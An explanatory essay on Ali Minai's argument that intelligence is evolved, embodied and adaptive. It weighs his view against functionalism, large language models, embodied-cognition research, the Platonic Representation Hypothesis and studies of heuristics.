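# Ali Minai's 3 Quarks Daily essays on intelligence as evolved, embodied and adaptive

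## Ali Minai, the essays and the view of intelligence they oppose

Ali Minai is an engineer and computational neuroscientist at the University of Cincinnati who has written essays on artificial intelligence (AI) for the web magazine 3 Quarks Daily since 2015. Across these essays, he argues that intelligence belongs to whole animals, which use it to survive and do well in the environments that shaped them. Minai calls this natural intelligence. He thinks much AI research has instead pursued an abstract ability to solve problems, which a computer could have without a body or a history.

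The essays span a decade in which artificial intelligence changed greatly. When the first appeared, in August 2015, no program had beaten a professional player at the board game Go without a handicap. By the last, in 2025, chatbots were writing software and passing professional examinations. Minai's argument stayed much the same, so the essays are a useful test of how well a biological account of intelligence explains machines that have no biology.

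### Minai's work and writing

Minai earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at the University of Virginia in 1991. His dissertation examined the robustness of feed-forward neural networks, in which signals pass one way, from input to output. According to the International Neural Network Society's biography, *Ali Minai*, he then spent two years there building computational models of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps an animal keep track of where it is. He moved to Cincinnati in 1993, where he became director of the Complex Adaptive Systems Laboratory. A complex adaptive system has many interacting parts and keeps changing its own behavior in response to its environment. Minai counts both brains and human societies as examples.

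The grants and papers on the University of Cincinnati's profile, *Ali A Minai, Ph.D*, include work on place cells in the rat hippocampus, which fire when the animal is at a particular spot; teams of uncrewed aircraft that search an area together; and the way ideas arise in group brainstorming. The largest grant, just under $1 million from the US National Science Foundation in 2012, paid for a study of creativity in human networks. The university's more recent faculty page, *Ali A. Minai, Ph.D*, lists his main interests as biologically inspired models of navigation and the relationship between natural and artificial intelligence. Although Minai criticizes neural networks in these essays, he has spent his career building them, and he was president of the International Neural Network Society in 2015–16, around the time of the first essay.

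3 Quarks Daily, which started in 2004, mostly links to writing published elsewhere. On Mondays it runs original essays by its editors and guest columnists, for general readers. Five of Minai's bear directly on intelligence:

- In *Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (31 August 2015), Minai asks whether the public warnings about AI are afraid of the right thing.
- In *Artificial Stupidity* (13 March 2017), the question is whether a machine could have humanlike intelligence without humanlike stupidity.
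- *Love and Loathing in the Time of ChatGPT* (early 2023) takes up what to make of ChatGPT, the chatbot that the company OpenAI had released in November 2022.
- *Thinking Through the Risks of AI* (2023), dated 3 April, opens with the question of how intelligent ChatGPT is and goes on to the dangers of such systems.
- In *Sweetening the Bitter Lesson* (September 2025), Minai asks what room remains for ideas from biology if the computer scientist Richard Sutton is right that general methods which scale with computation beat building in human knowledge.

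Minai later stated his view much more briefly, under the heading "Natural AI", in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which gathers contributions from several researchers. He proposes that people who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, should think of the task as creating "artificial living species", which would require developmental and evolutionary biology as well as neuroscience.

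In *Deep Intelligence* (2023), a position paper published in *Cognitive Computation*, Minai sets out a framework of the same name, in which intelligence needs three kinds of depth. Structural depth means many levels of organization in brain and body, functional depth means that each level does its own distinct work, and adaptive depth means that change happens on several timescales, from evolution down to behavior in the moment. The paper combines findings from other fields into an argument and reports no new experiment. It adds detailed biological mechanisms and more than 180 references to the argument that the essays make in ordinary language.

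The journal received the manuscript in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, and accepted it in February 2023, by which time the text cited ChatGPT. Minai therefore cannot have built the framework to explain away ChatGPT, the system most readers now want to test it on. The dates also mean that the paper's specific complaints about AI describe the technology of 2022.

### Intelligence as a computation

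Minai opposes the view that intelligence consists of capabilities, such as reasoning, planning and using language, and that researchers can specify each capability by saying what output should follow from each input. The view also holds that any machine that computes those outputs has the capability, whatever it is made of. Philosophers call the general position functionalism, and the version that identifies the relevant functions with computations is the computational theory of mind.

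The strongest motive for this view is that different kinds of hardware can perform the same computation. An abacus, a mechanical calculator and a silicon chip can all add. The sum depends on the pattern of steps, and the beads or transistors matter only because they implement it. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing generalized the point by describing a single machine that could carry out any step-by-step procedure, given the right instructions. If thinking is such a procedure, then a suitable computer can think, and the brain is just the first hardware in which people encountered thinking.

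In a well-known thought experiment that takes this further, a surgeon replaces one neuron in a person's brain with a device that responds to every incoming signal exactly as the neuron did. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person's behavior does not change. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one until none are left. Anyone who holds that intelligence requires living tissue must choose between two unattractive answers. They can say at which replacement it vanished, though the person went on talking and solving problems throughout, or they can say that it faded without any outward sign.

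But the surgeon copied a whole brain, neuron by neuron, with everything that evolution and a lifetime had put into it, and left it connected to a body. The thought experiment therefore supports the claim that intelligence can exist in a different material much more strongly than the claim that programming reasoning or language alone would produce intelligence.

Minai objects to this second step. In *Deep Intelligence* he calls "dualistic" the idea that researchers can separate what intelligence does "completely from its natural biological substrate". The word recalls the old philosophical division between mind and body, with software now in the place of the mind. He still ends the paper with a program for building intelligent machines out of "computational or physical models", which he says need not reproduce every molecule or every voltage spike. Minai also abstracts, but he wants to start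 from the whole animal, including its body and the way it develops, while the mainstream starts from a few things that educated humans do well.

Minai separately argues that intelligence can't be specified as a list of capabilities, because nobody has a definitive list of the tasks an intelligent being must perform. Engineers can combine systems for any number of tasks, N, and the result will still face task N + 1. An animal meets the new situation with the one integrated system it already has. This argument counts against building intelligence by combining specialist programs, which is how Minai in 2023 expected much of the field to proceed. It is weaker against a single system that learns from very broad data and picks up tasks no engineer listed, and AI had by then started moving in that direction.

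### From hand-written rules to large language models

From the 1950s to roughly the 1980s, most AI research was symbolic. Programmers represented facts as symbols and wrote explicit rules for manipulating them. A medical program of the 1970s might hold several hundred rules, each of the form "if the patient has these signs, then consider this infection", and work through them to reach a diagnosis. Such programs could explain their conclusions and did well in narrow fields, but they failed on cases their rules didn't cover. People also turned out to be unable to write down most of what they know, such as how they recognize a friend's face.

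A neural network learns its behavior from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. It consists of many simple units, loosely modeled on nerve cells, joined by connections of adjustable strength. A network that labels photographs receives each one as numbers. Each unit adds up its inputs, weighted by the strength of the connections, and passes on a result, until the network produces a label. The labels are random at first. A training procedure compares each label with the correct one, calculates how each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts every strength slightly to reduce it. After millions of repetitions, the network can label photographs that were not in its training data. Deep learning is the same method with many layers of units.

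The change came one field at a time. Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* describes a 1970s speech-recognition competition, sponsored by the US defense research agency DARPA, in which entrants that relied on statistics and much more computation beat those that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Image-recognition researchers switched to deep learning after 2012, and language researchers followed within a few years.

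Minai thinks the many researchers who welcomed the return of neural networks in the 1980s as a return to biology were largely mistaken. The units resemble neurons in name, and the design of convolutional networks does borrow from the visual system of mammals. In most other cases, on his reading, engineers replaced hand-written serial programs with parallel programs fitted to data, and kept the assumption that the function can be reproduced without the organism. Minai therefore sees the great divide in the history of AI, between rules and learning, as a divide within the computational view.

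Large language models (LLMs) now dominate the discussion. An LLM is a neural network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and usually trained further to be useful and well behaved. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "the spider spins a", for example, "web" gets a high probability and "treaty" a very low one. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, so an answer of five hundred tokens takes five hundred runs.

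In the first and longest stage of training, the network learns to predict the next token in existing text, so the correct answer is always available. The training procedure adjusts the network's connections to make that token more probable, and repeats this over a large share of everything people have put into digital form. The task is simple, but it can teach the network a lot, because capturing something about mathematics or anger helps a great deal in predicting the last line of a proof or an angry customer's reply. Developers then train the network further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

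LLMs gave the computational view its most persuasive evidence so far. People had long treated language and reasoning as the highest forms of intelligence, and LLMs displayed a good deal of both without senses, limbs or a childhood. They also sharpened Minai's question, since everything such a model has learned about spiders or anger comes from the words of people who had encountered them.

### Older forms of the same idea

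Minai writes that the ideas in *Deep Intelligence* are "not very new in themselves", and he credits biology, neuroscience, cognitive science and robotics with having explored them. They belong to a tradition called embodied cognition, which holds that perception, thought and action depend on an agent's physical form. Three of the forerunners Minai cites show what the tradition contributed.

In 1984 the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg published *Vehicles*, a book of thought experiments. One of the simplest vehicles is a cart with two light sensors at the front and a motor on each rear wheel. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, a lamp to the left speeds up the left wheel, and the cart swerves away to the right. If the wires are crossed, the cart turns toward the lamp and speeds up until it hits it. Onlookers would call the first cart timid and the second aggressive, though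 neither contains a goal or any description of a lamp. A very simple mechanism can produce behavior that looks purposeful if it sits in the right body. Minai compares the earliest animals to such vehicles, with rigid senses wired almost directly to rigid muscles. Evolution then elaborated the senses, the muscles and, above all, the nervous system between them.

Rodney Brooks built robots on a similar idea at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s. Robots of the time typically built an internal model of the room, computed a plan, and only then moved, often so slowly that the room had changed. Brooks's subsumption architecture replaced the central model with a stack of simple control layers, each of which connects sensing to action by itself. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, one above it makes the robot wander, and another sends it toward distant places.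 A higher layer can override the signals of a lower one, but if the higher layer fails, the robot still avoids walls. This approach became known as behavior-based robotics. Minai sees the same principle in animals, whose brains select and combine ready-made patterns of movement without directing each muscle. Brooks has stayed in the argument, and a week after Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*, he posted a reply titled *A Better Lesson*.

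The developmental psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith extended the idea to children in a 1994 book that treats development as the changing behavior of one system made up of brain, body and surroundings. Newborns held upright with their feet on a surface make stepping movements, which disappear after a couple of months. Thelen's best-known work traced much of this change to the legs, which grow heavier faster than they grow stronger. When she and her colleagues held infants in water up to the chest, the stepping increased, and when they added small weights to the legs of infants who still stepped, it decreased. The usual explanation had been that the maturing brain suppressed a reflex, but a theory of the brain alone would have missed the part played by the legs.

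By the 2000s these strands had a common name, embodied intelligence. *Robots* (2022), an essay on the past and future of robotics, credits a book by Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard with making the approach popular. They argued that intelligence emerges from the interactions of brain, body and environment. Minai's position is very close to theirs, but he adds more evolutionary and developmental biology than most roboticists had used, and he demands that all of it go into one integrated system.

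Minai acknowledges that the mainstream favored large networks trained on data because they "produce more immediate benefits". The behavior-based approach reached millions of homes in the robot vacuum cleaners of iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, but these are far from having general intelligence. In *Deep Intelligence*, Minai names evolutionary, developmental and cognitive robotics as the likelier route to general intelligence, but concedes that the work there "is at a very early stage" and still handles one function at a time.

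## Why Minai ties intelligence to a body and its environment

In *Deep Intelligence*, Minai describes intelligence as an inherent understanding of the world that lets an animal exploit its surroundings "opportunistically and pervasively for productive survival". His examples are a spider weaving a web, an octopus changing color to hide, a leopard stalking deer and a person shopping for groceries. He thinks the shopper's behavior is more complex because the human body and nervous system are more complex, but he treats all four as the same kind of intelligence. Minai thinks it absurd to call any single function, such as vision or language, intelligent, so a program that only recognizes faces doesn't qualify.

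### How far the definition reaches

In *Thinking Through the Risks of AI* (April 2023), Minai limited intelligence to animals with a central nervous system. That excludes plants, bacteria and jellyfish, whose nerve cells mostly form a diffuse net. By 2025 he attributed some degree of intelligence to all living organisms, and allowed that agents that were never alive could be intelligent too. *Position Paper: Bounded Alignment* (2025) defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's capacity to make use of its environment "productively, actively, creatively, and opportunistically". The agent may be physical or virtual, but it must be able to do this in almost every situation it meets in its native environment, including very novel ones.

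Minai also uses "specific form" instead of the usual word "embodiment", because people tend to take embodiment to mean the outward body. He thinks intelligence depends on structure at every scale, down to cells and molecules in a physical agent and across a similar range of levels in a virtual one.

The 2025 definition therefore doesn't require biology. A software agent in a simulated world would qualify if it acted on its own behalf there and coped with nearly everything that happened to it. *NeuroAI and Beyond* also accepts simulated systems, counting them as embodied if they sense and act on their environment in a continuous loop and keep an identity over time. Minai had been much more doubtful in *Deep Intelligence*, where he objected that a simulated agent need not obey the laws of physics and learns from a selective, distorted picture of reality. He thought it unrealistic to expect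 such an agent to be intelligent in the real world. The phrase "native environment" makes the two positions compatible, because an agent could be intelligent inside its simulation but not in the real world.

A definition this broad is open to an objection about animals' inherited skills. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, point out that we wouldn't call an individual pigeon intelligent for finding its way home from more than 100 kilometers away, any more than we'd call a person intelligent for learning to walk. Evolution gave the skill to most of the species, so they credit the species with the intelligence. The same objection applies to Minai's spider. He can answer that evolution is one of the processes that make an animal intelligent, so an inherited skill belongs to the spider as much as a learned one would. But then "intelligence" covers almost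 everything a healthy animal does well, and the term no longer distinguishes the abilities many people want explained, such as a crow's ability to solve a puzzle that no crow has met before.

### The seven features

In *Deep Intelligence*, Minai reserves the term "intelligent system" for systems that have seven features of natural intelligence, each to some degree:

- Animals are autonomous. Their behavior comes out of the interaction between the animal and its surroundings, driven by its own motives and emotions, and no outside user sets the task.
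- Intelligence belongs to the whole animal. On Minai's account, a cat hunting a mouse never has to reconcile separate reports from its eyes, ears and memory, because it meets the world as a single system.
- Animals work in real time. They take in sensations and produce behavior continuously, often learn from very little experience, and can't stop to train on a stored dataset, apart from limited periods of mental rehearsal and memory consolidation.
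- They are adaptive on every timescale that Minai includes in adaptive depth, so learning is only one part of it.
- They are versatile. One brain and body performs every function, and the functions fit together because they evolved and developed together.
- They are resilient, meaning that they survive situations nothing prepared them for. Minai attributes this to modular construction, coordination among the modules and diversity of function.
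- Their intelligence is evolvable. Over several hundred million years, very simple nervous systems gave rise to far more complex ones.

This is a good description of animals, but it mixes what makes something intelligent with how animals came to be that way. A mule is almost always sterile, so nothing will evolve from it, but nobody thinks that makes it less intelligent than a horse. Minai could reply that evolvability belongs to a type of design and that the mule shares the horse's. Even so, an engineer could presumably build one very capable machine whose design couldn't be developed any further. Adaptivity is also separable from the rest. People with severe amnesia can't form lasting new memories, but many can still hold a conversation and reason through a problem. Autonomy matters most of the seven, because Minai's later argument depends on it.

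### The argument from affordances

Minai's 2025 argument against abstract intelligence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence serves an agent's own objectives in its environment.
2. What the agent can perceive and do there depends on its form.
3. Open-ended intelligence has no finite formal description.
4. Intelligence therefore can't be abstracted from the agent that has it.

Philosophers who disagree with Minai about AI can accept much of his starting point. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They agree that success depends on where the agent is. For example, a language model on a server in the desert with no power source can do nothing, and a person in the deep sea can do little more. They also share Minai's view that nobody has a definitive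 list of tasks for measuring general intelligence. But they conclude that AI systems have "strange intelligence", a mixture of superhuman abilities and surprising failures unlike the familiar human pattern. They accept that an AI system's goals come from its makers, but they don't treat this as a reason to deny that it is intelligent.

Minai doesn't count systems built purely to serve human purposes as intelligent, and calls them "glorified screwdrivers". But animals didn't choose their goals either. Evolution supplied hunger and fear, much as engineers supply a training objective. Minai's best reply is probably that an animal's goals help keep it alive. A spider that catches nothing starves, whereas a chess program that loses every game goes on running. That is a real difference, but it seems to bear on agency more than on intelligence. An engineer uses the same intelligence to design a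 bridge for a client as to design a raft to save her own life.

The premise about form rests on affordances, a term Minai takes from the psychologist James Gibson for the possibilities of perception and action that an environment offers an animal. A person can pick up a cup and drink from it, but a dog has no hand to lift it with. A bat can use sonar to locate a moth in the dark that a person nearby would not perceive. An affordance is therefore a relation between an animal and a thing. Minai adds that agents can gain affordances through practice or tools and lose them through injury.

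These examples show that form limits what an intelligence can work on, but not that the intelligence can't exist in another form. A surgeon who injures her hands can no longer operate, but she can still diagnose. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for the echoes, and submarines use sonar. Bats, people and submarines detect different things at different ranges, but all locate objects by their echoes.

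Minai's image of the pinwheel, from *Artificial Stupidity*, has the same limitation. A pinwheel spins because the wind meets blades of a certain shape, and no part of it calculates the rotation. The image illustrates well how behavior can come from form and environment together, but it supports dependence on form much better than dependence on material, since a paper pinwheel and a plastic one of the same shape both spin. Minai can respond that a computer simulation of a pinwheel moves no air. But a simulated chess move is still a chess move, so the disagreement depends on whether intelligence is more like spinning or more like chess. Walking and grasping look more like spinning, while proving a theorem looks more like chess.

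A functionalist can also accept everything Minai says about form and include it in the specification of the function to reproduce. That function would then run from sensors to muscles and back through the environment, and a sufficiently detailed simulation would include the body. Minai concedes most of this by allowing virtual agents. His remaining claim is about organization. He holds that anyone who wants general intelligence must reproduce senses, drives and means of action together, and can't expect to get it from language or reasoning alone.

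The premise about finite descriptions is the weakest of the three. Minai supports it by observing that an agent's implicit goals may be arbitrarily complex, and hidden even from the agent, so that its behavior is "open-ended and unknowable" in advance. That is reason to think the behavior is unpredictable, but not that nobody could describe the mechanism behind it. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, though nobody could write out all the games. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, even though each program is a finite text. The human genome is also finite, at about three billion letters, although it takes a womb and an upbringing as well to produce an adult.

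The premise therefore needs further argument, and it also conflicts with Minai's own plans. *Deep Intelligence* proposes that engineers define standard repertoires of modules, architectures and adaptive mechanisms, along with operations for growing and reconfiguring them, which amounts to a finite description of a system with open-ended behavior. Minai could still defend a weaker premise, that a description of the agent alone leaves out the environment that will keep changing it. That omission would make it hard for designers to guarantee the agent's behavior, but it wouldn't stop them from building the agent.

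### Whether different systems learn the same world

The affordance argument suggests that systems with different senses should end up with different pictures of the world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose nearly the opposite in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They treat images and text as two projections of one underlying reality, and hypothesize that neural networks trained on either will converge on the same statistical model of it as they grow more capable. They think brains and machines face the same basic problem of finding the structure behind their inputs. If they are right, a system's senses may affect how fast it learns more than what it ends up learning.

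Their test relies on the fact that a network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a position in space. Inputs that the network treats as similar lie close together. Huh and colleagues took images and their captions from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and compared the neighborhoods. For each image they found the nearest other images, and for its caption the nearest other captions. With ten neighbors, the score for item *i* is

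$$s_i = \frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{10}$$

where *N* is the set of ten nearest items. The average runs from 0, when the neighborhoods never overlap, to 1, when they always match. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models. The scores only reached 0.16, however, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is strong agreement or weak. Chance would give about 0.01.

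They also offer a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Suppose a network places two observations close together when they occur together more often than chance predicts, which the pointwise mutual information measures:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If every event had exactly one image and one description, these probabilities would be the same for images and text, and both networks would arrive at the same similarities. Models trained only on text give this some support, since they place color words roughly as far apart as people perceive the colors to be. But real descriptions don't match events one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that an image can't easily express a belief in free speech.

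Later tests narrowed the hypothesis without refuting it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffled the pairings between inputs to see how high the similarity scores were when no relationship existed. Larger models scored higher even then. After correcting for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though the models still matched in which items were neighbors.

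In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the ten-neighbor score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Finding the same ten items among millions is a much harder test, but agreement between models of the same type held steady as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues explain the difference with a photograph of a car. In a large collection, both models find reasonable matches, but they organize cars differently. The vision model's nearest match is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car, whatever its pose.

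More recent results are mixed. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, attribute the mismatch to the data and expect it to persist at any scale. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share fine semantic distinctions that match human judgments. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the original trend still holds for newer language models when the captions are clean and informative. With such captions, scores between vision and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same type.

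So a network trained only on text learns a good deal about which things in the visible world belong together. This counts against any version of Minai's view in which a system without senses learns nothing about the world. The finer structure of what the network learns still depends on the kind of input. Koepke and colleagues describe the result as overlapping *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as each organism perceives it. Like Minai, they use the bat as an example and cite Gibson.

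Minai could also reply that people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the agreement that remains may show the two kinds of model converging on the world as humans see it. Captions and photographs also hardly test affordances, which concern what an agent can do. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have barely examined the hypothesis in models that predict the results of actions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that the hypothesis may need a more active, task-based account of representation. A more direct test of Minai's view would train networks to control very different bodies in the same room and compare what they learned about the cup.

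Abstract reasoning is harder for Minai to tie to the body. He thinks it grew out of bodily experience, and *Deep Intelligence* cites evidence that birds have some sense of number, along with a suggestion that the brain's abstract representations build on its older maps of physical space. But an ability that began in bodily experience can develop beyond it. The French mathematician Bernard Morin, blind from childhood, helped work out how to turn a sphere inside out, which is famously difficult to visualize, and AI systems without bodies now prove theorems. Herbst and colleagues found that a language model's agreement with vision models correlated with its scores on tests of general knowledge, but not significantly with its scores on mathematical word problems. This is only a correlation across 21 models, but it suggests that mathematical skill depends less than factual knowledge does on a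 picture of the world that vision would also supply.

### Organisms, origins and engineering

In his essays, Minai conflates three claims that need different evidence: that only organisms are intelligent, that intelligence arose through bodies and evolution, and that copying biology is the best way to build it.

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who studies intelligence in cells and tissues as well as in animals, rejects restricting intelligence to organisms. In *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, he asks why evolution should have an "eternal monopoly" on producing systems with goals and the intelligence to pursue them. If the chemistry of cells can support a mind, he sees no good reason why engineers couldn't arrange matter to do the same. Levin also rejects the view that minds are computers, and much of what he says about cells and bodies would fit Minai's position.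 Minai's hope for artificial living species would make no sense if only evolution could produce intelligence. His 2025 definition drops the restriction, and the essays are more persuasive without it.

The historical claim is well supported, since every agreed example of general intelligence is an animal with a body and a long evolutionary past. *NeuroAI and Beyond* hypothesizes from such facts that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. But animals share many traits because they have a common ancestor. They all have DNA, for example, and few people would conclude that general intelligence requires it. To single out the body, Minai needs to explain what it contributes to intelligence. Affordances supply part of that explanation, which is most convincing for perception and movement.

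Evolutionary history doesn't settle whether engineers should copy biology, because evolution had to build on what already existed and keep every generation alive, constraints that engineers don't face. Minai grants that the animal may be a "kludge", a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to work, but he argues that AI researchers should respect it because it is intelligent in ways that human designs are not. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022) recommends a more selective approach, which keeps the organizing principles of natural intelligence and leaves out the accidental details of particular organisms. Minai's modules and growth operations are already a selection of this kind. Telling a principle from an accident is hard, and engineers can do it only if they know what each biological process does for the animal.

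## What evolution, development, learning and behavior contribute

*Deep Intelligence* traces an animal's abilities to four processes that run at different speeds. Evolution takes thousands to millions of years, development takes months or years, learning takes from seconds to a lifetime, and behavior forms in fractions of a second. Each process narrows the problem left for the next. In ordinary machine learning, by contrast, engineers pick a fairly uniform network, start it with random connections, and leave all further adaptation to training.

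### From genes to movement

Evolution mainly supplies inductive bias, the structure a learner has before it sees any data. Every learner needs some. For example, infinitely many curves pass through three points on a graph, so nobody can predict a fourth point without already preferring some curves, such as smooth ones. In mammals, genes lay out connections in the visual cortex that let the young quickly learn to detect visual features. Inherited spinal circuits, matched to the muscles, let many animals walk or swim right after birth.

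But a genome can't specify a finished brain, as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ connections. It takes about 37 bits to pick out one neuron among 10¹¹, so a list of where every connection goes would need

$$10^{14} \times 37 \approx 4 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

The genome has about 6 × 10⁹ bits, roughly 600,000 times too few to specify every neural connection, so genes must encode rules for growing a brain. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2024), by Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues, tested whether such a short code could carry useful skills. They compressed the connections of artificial networks by several orders of magnitude, then rebuilt the networks from the compressed code. Some of the rebuilt networks performed almost as well as fully trained ones before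 any further training. The code came from ordinary training, so the experiment shows that a short code can carry useful skills, but not that only evolution can produce one.

Minai thinks AI has more to learn from how evolution builds complex organisms without breaking them, which he attributes mainly to modularity. The economist Herbert Simon explained the advantage in 1962 with a story about two watchmakers. Each watch has 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart if the maker is interrupted. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, a maker who assembles the whole watch in one go succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about once in 23,000 attempts. A maker who builds stable units of ten parts finishes each unit about 90% of the time, and an interruption destroys only the unfinished unit. Evolution similarly duplicates, varies and recombines parts that already work.

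Development then builds the individual in stages. Minai stresses that it releases the body's degrees of freedom, the independent ways it can move, a few at a time. If a body had ten joints that could each take ten positions, an infant exploring every combination would face 10¹⁰ postures. If the joints instead came into use in pairs, and each pair settled before the next began, the infant would face 100 postures per pair, or 500 in total. The reduction is that large only if what the infant learns with a few joints remains useful once the others come into use. Minai expects that it usually does, because simple actions become building blocks for complex ones, as words do for sentences.

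Learning fits the growing body and brain to the place where the animal lives. In one model from Minai's laboratory, a simple network based on the hippocampus first learned to represent locations without instruction. It could then learn to navigate to a goal from a single rewarded experience. Minai reserves supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the correct answer, mostly for later skills such as dancing or mathematics.

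Behavior is the fourth process because even a trained animal has to assemble each action afresh. The brain does this by combining synergies, ready-made patterns of movement that each coordinate a group of muscles. This lets a body with fairly slow nerve cells react quickly. Minai regards thinking as the same kind of coordinated activity without the muscles.

### An illustration: learning to walk

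A child learning to walk shows how the four processes work together. Evolution supplies legs, a pelvis that can carry an upright body, and spinal circuits that produce rhythmic stepping. Nadia Dominici and colleagues recorded muscle activity in newborns for *Locomotor Primitives in Newborn Babies and Their Development* (2011) and found two basic activation patterns. Toddlers kept both and added two more. The researchers found similar patterns in rats, cats, macaques and guinea fowl.

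Over the next year, development makes the legs strong enough for the weight they carry, a change that Thelen showed to matter greatly. The child learns the rest through practice. *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), by Karen Adolph and colleagues, reported that toddlers at play averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. Each step is also a behavior, put together in the moment from reflexes, balance and the swing of the leg. The leg's shape helps produce the step. Around 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer built two-legged machines that walked down a gentle slope with no motor and no controller.

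The transition between stages isn't always smooth. Adolph had found earlier that experienced crawlers learn to avoid slopes too steep for them, but the same infants often go straight over the edge when they start to walk. They have to learn the limits again for the new posture. Learning can also replace something the earlier processes supplied. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Javed, a former student of Richard Sutton's, says that people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are can't walk at all at first, but can relearn over two or three years by watching their feet.

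### Three kinds of depth

Evolution, development, learning and behavior together make up adaptive depth, which Minai considers the most important kind of depth for AI. An animal's structural depth runs from muscles and sensory receptors through the spinal cord and brainstem to the neocortex, each a complicated network of its own. Its functional depth is the division of work among these levels. For example, the spinal cord generates rhythms and the hippocampus keeps track of places. An artificial network of a hundred identical layers has plenty of structural depth but almost no functional depth.

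In Minai's model of how animals grew more complex, a hard periphery (the senses, muscles and skeleton) surrounds a soft core (the nervous system). The periphery kept fairly fixed designs, such as the arrangement of receptors in the retina or the two matching sides of the body, while the core gained many more adjustable connections. They evolved together, so an animal rarely has senses its brain can't use or limbs it can't control. In the line leading to humans, the core grew much faster than the periphery, and Minai attributes language and symbolic reasoning to the layers this growth added.

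Experiments on newborn ferrets suggest that evolution doesn't have to specify all of the core's structure. Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected the nerves from the eye into the pathway that normally serves hearing. The auditory cortex developed cells that responded to edges at particular angles, much as the visual cortex does, and the ferrets treated light signals arriving by this route as something they saw. A good part of the cortex therefore seems to be a general learner that organizes itself around its input. But the maps these cells formed were less orderly than those in a normal visual cortex, which suggests that inherited wiring contributes too. Both findings are compatible with Minai's view that the neocortex is a "generic processor" that never works without more specialized structures around it.

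### Artificial stupidity

The psychologist Amos Tversky joked that his colleagues studied artificial intelligence while he studied natural stupidity. He and Daniel Kahneman had shown that people rely on heuristics, quick rules of thumb that lead to predictable errors. People who have just read about a plane crash, for example, tend to overestimate the danger of flying. In his 2017 essay *Artificial Stupidity*, Minai argues that such errors come with the ability to act at all on little time and information. The shortcuts come from evolved instincts and emotions, as when a frightened deer runs before it knows what moved in the grass. Minai therefore suspects that a machine can't have humanlike intelligence without some natural stupidity, and that AI researchers who aim for pure rationality are repeating the mistake of economists who modeled people as perfectly rational.

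John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, reached a similar view in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015). He writes that evolution filled the mind with "tricks, hacks, and heuristics", and that a program that makes its owner intelligent about one thing makes the owner stupid about others.

Researchers on ecological rationality, led by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, go further and deny that most heuristics are stupid. They judge a rule by how well it suits its environment. *Chasing Laplace's Demon* (2012), a guest post for Scientific American, gives the example of investors who divide their money equally among *N* options. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared this 1/*N* rule with 14 more sophisticated methods and found that none did consistently better. They estimated that, with 50 assets, the standard optimizing method would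 need about 6,000 months of data to outperform the 1/*N* rule.

The reason is statistical. A predictor's expected squared error has three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is error from wrong assumptions, and variance is error from reacting to accidents in a small sample. The 1/*N* rule has some bias but no variance, because it estimates nothing from the data. It loses its advantage once there is enough data to estimate the alternatives well. Heuristics can also fail when conditions change. Buying shares in companies people had heard of worked in a rising market, but did badly when Michael Boyd tested it in a falling one.

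This supports Minai's view that shortcuts are useful, but weakens their link to instinct. People didn't evolve to pick shares, and a statistician could recommend the 1/*N* rule for a machine with no emotions. Rich and Gureckis (2019), in *Lessons for artificial intelligence from the study of natural stupidity*, trace bias in both people and algorithms to causes that include incomplete data and learning from the results of one's own decisions. A company that never sees how rejected applicants would have performed can't discover that it was wrong to reject them, whether a manager or a program made the choice.

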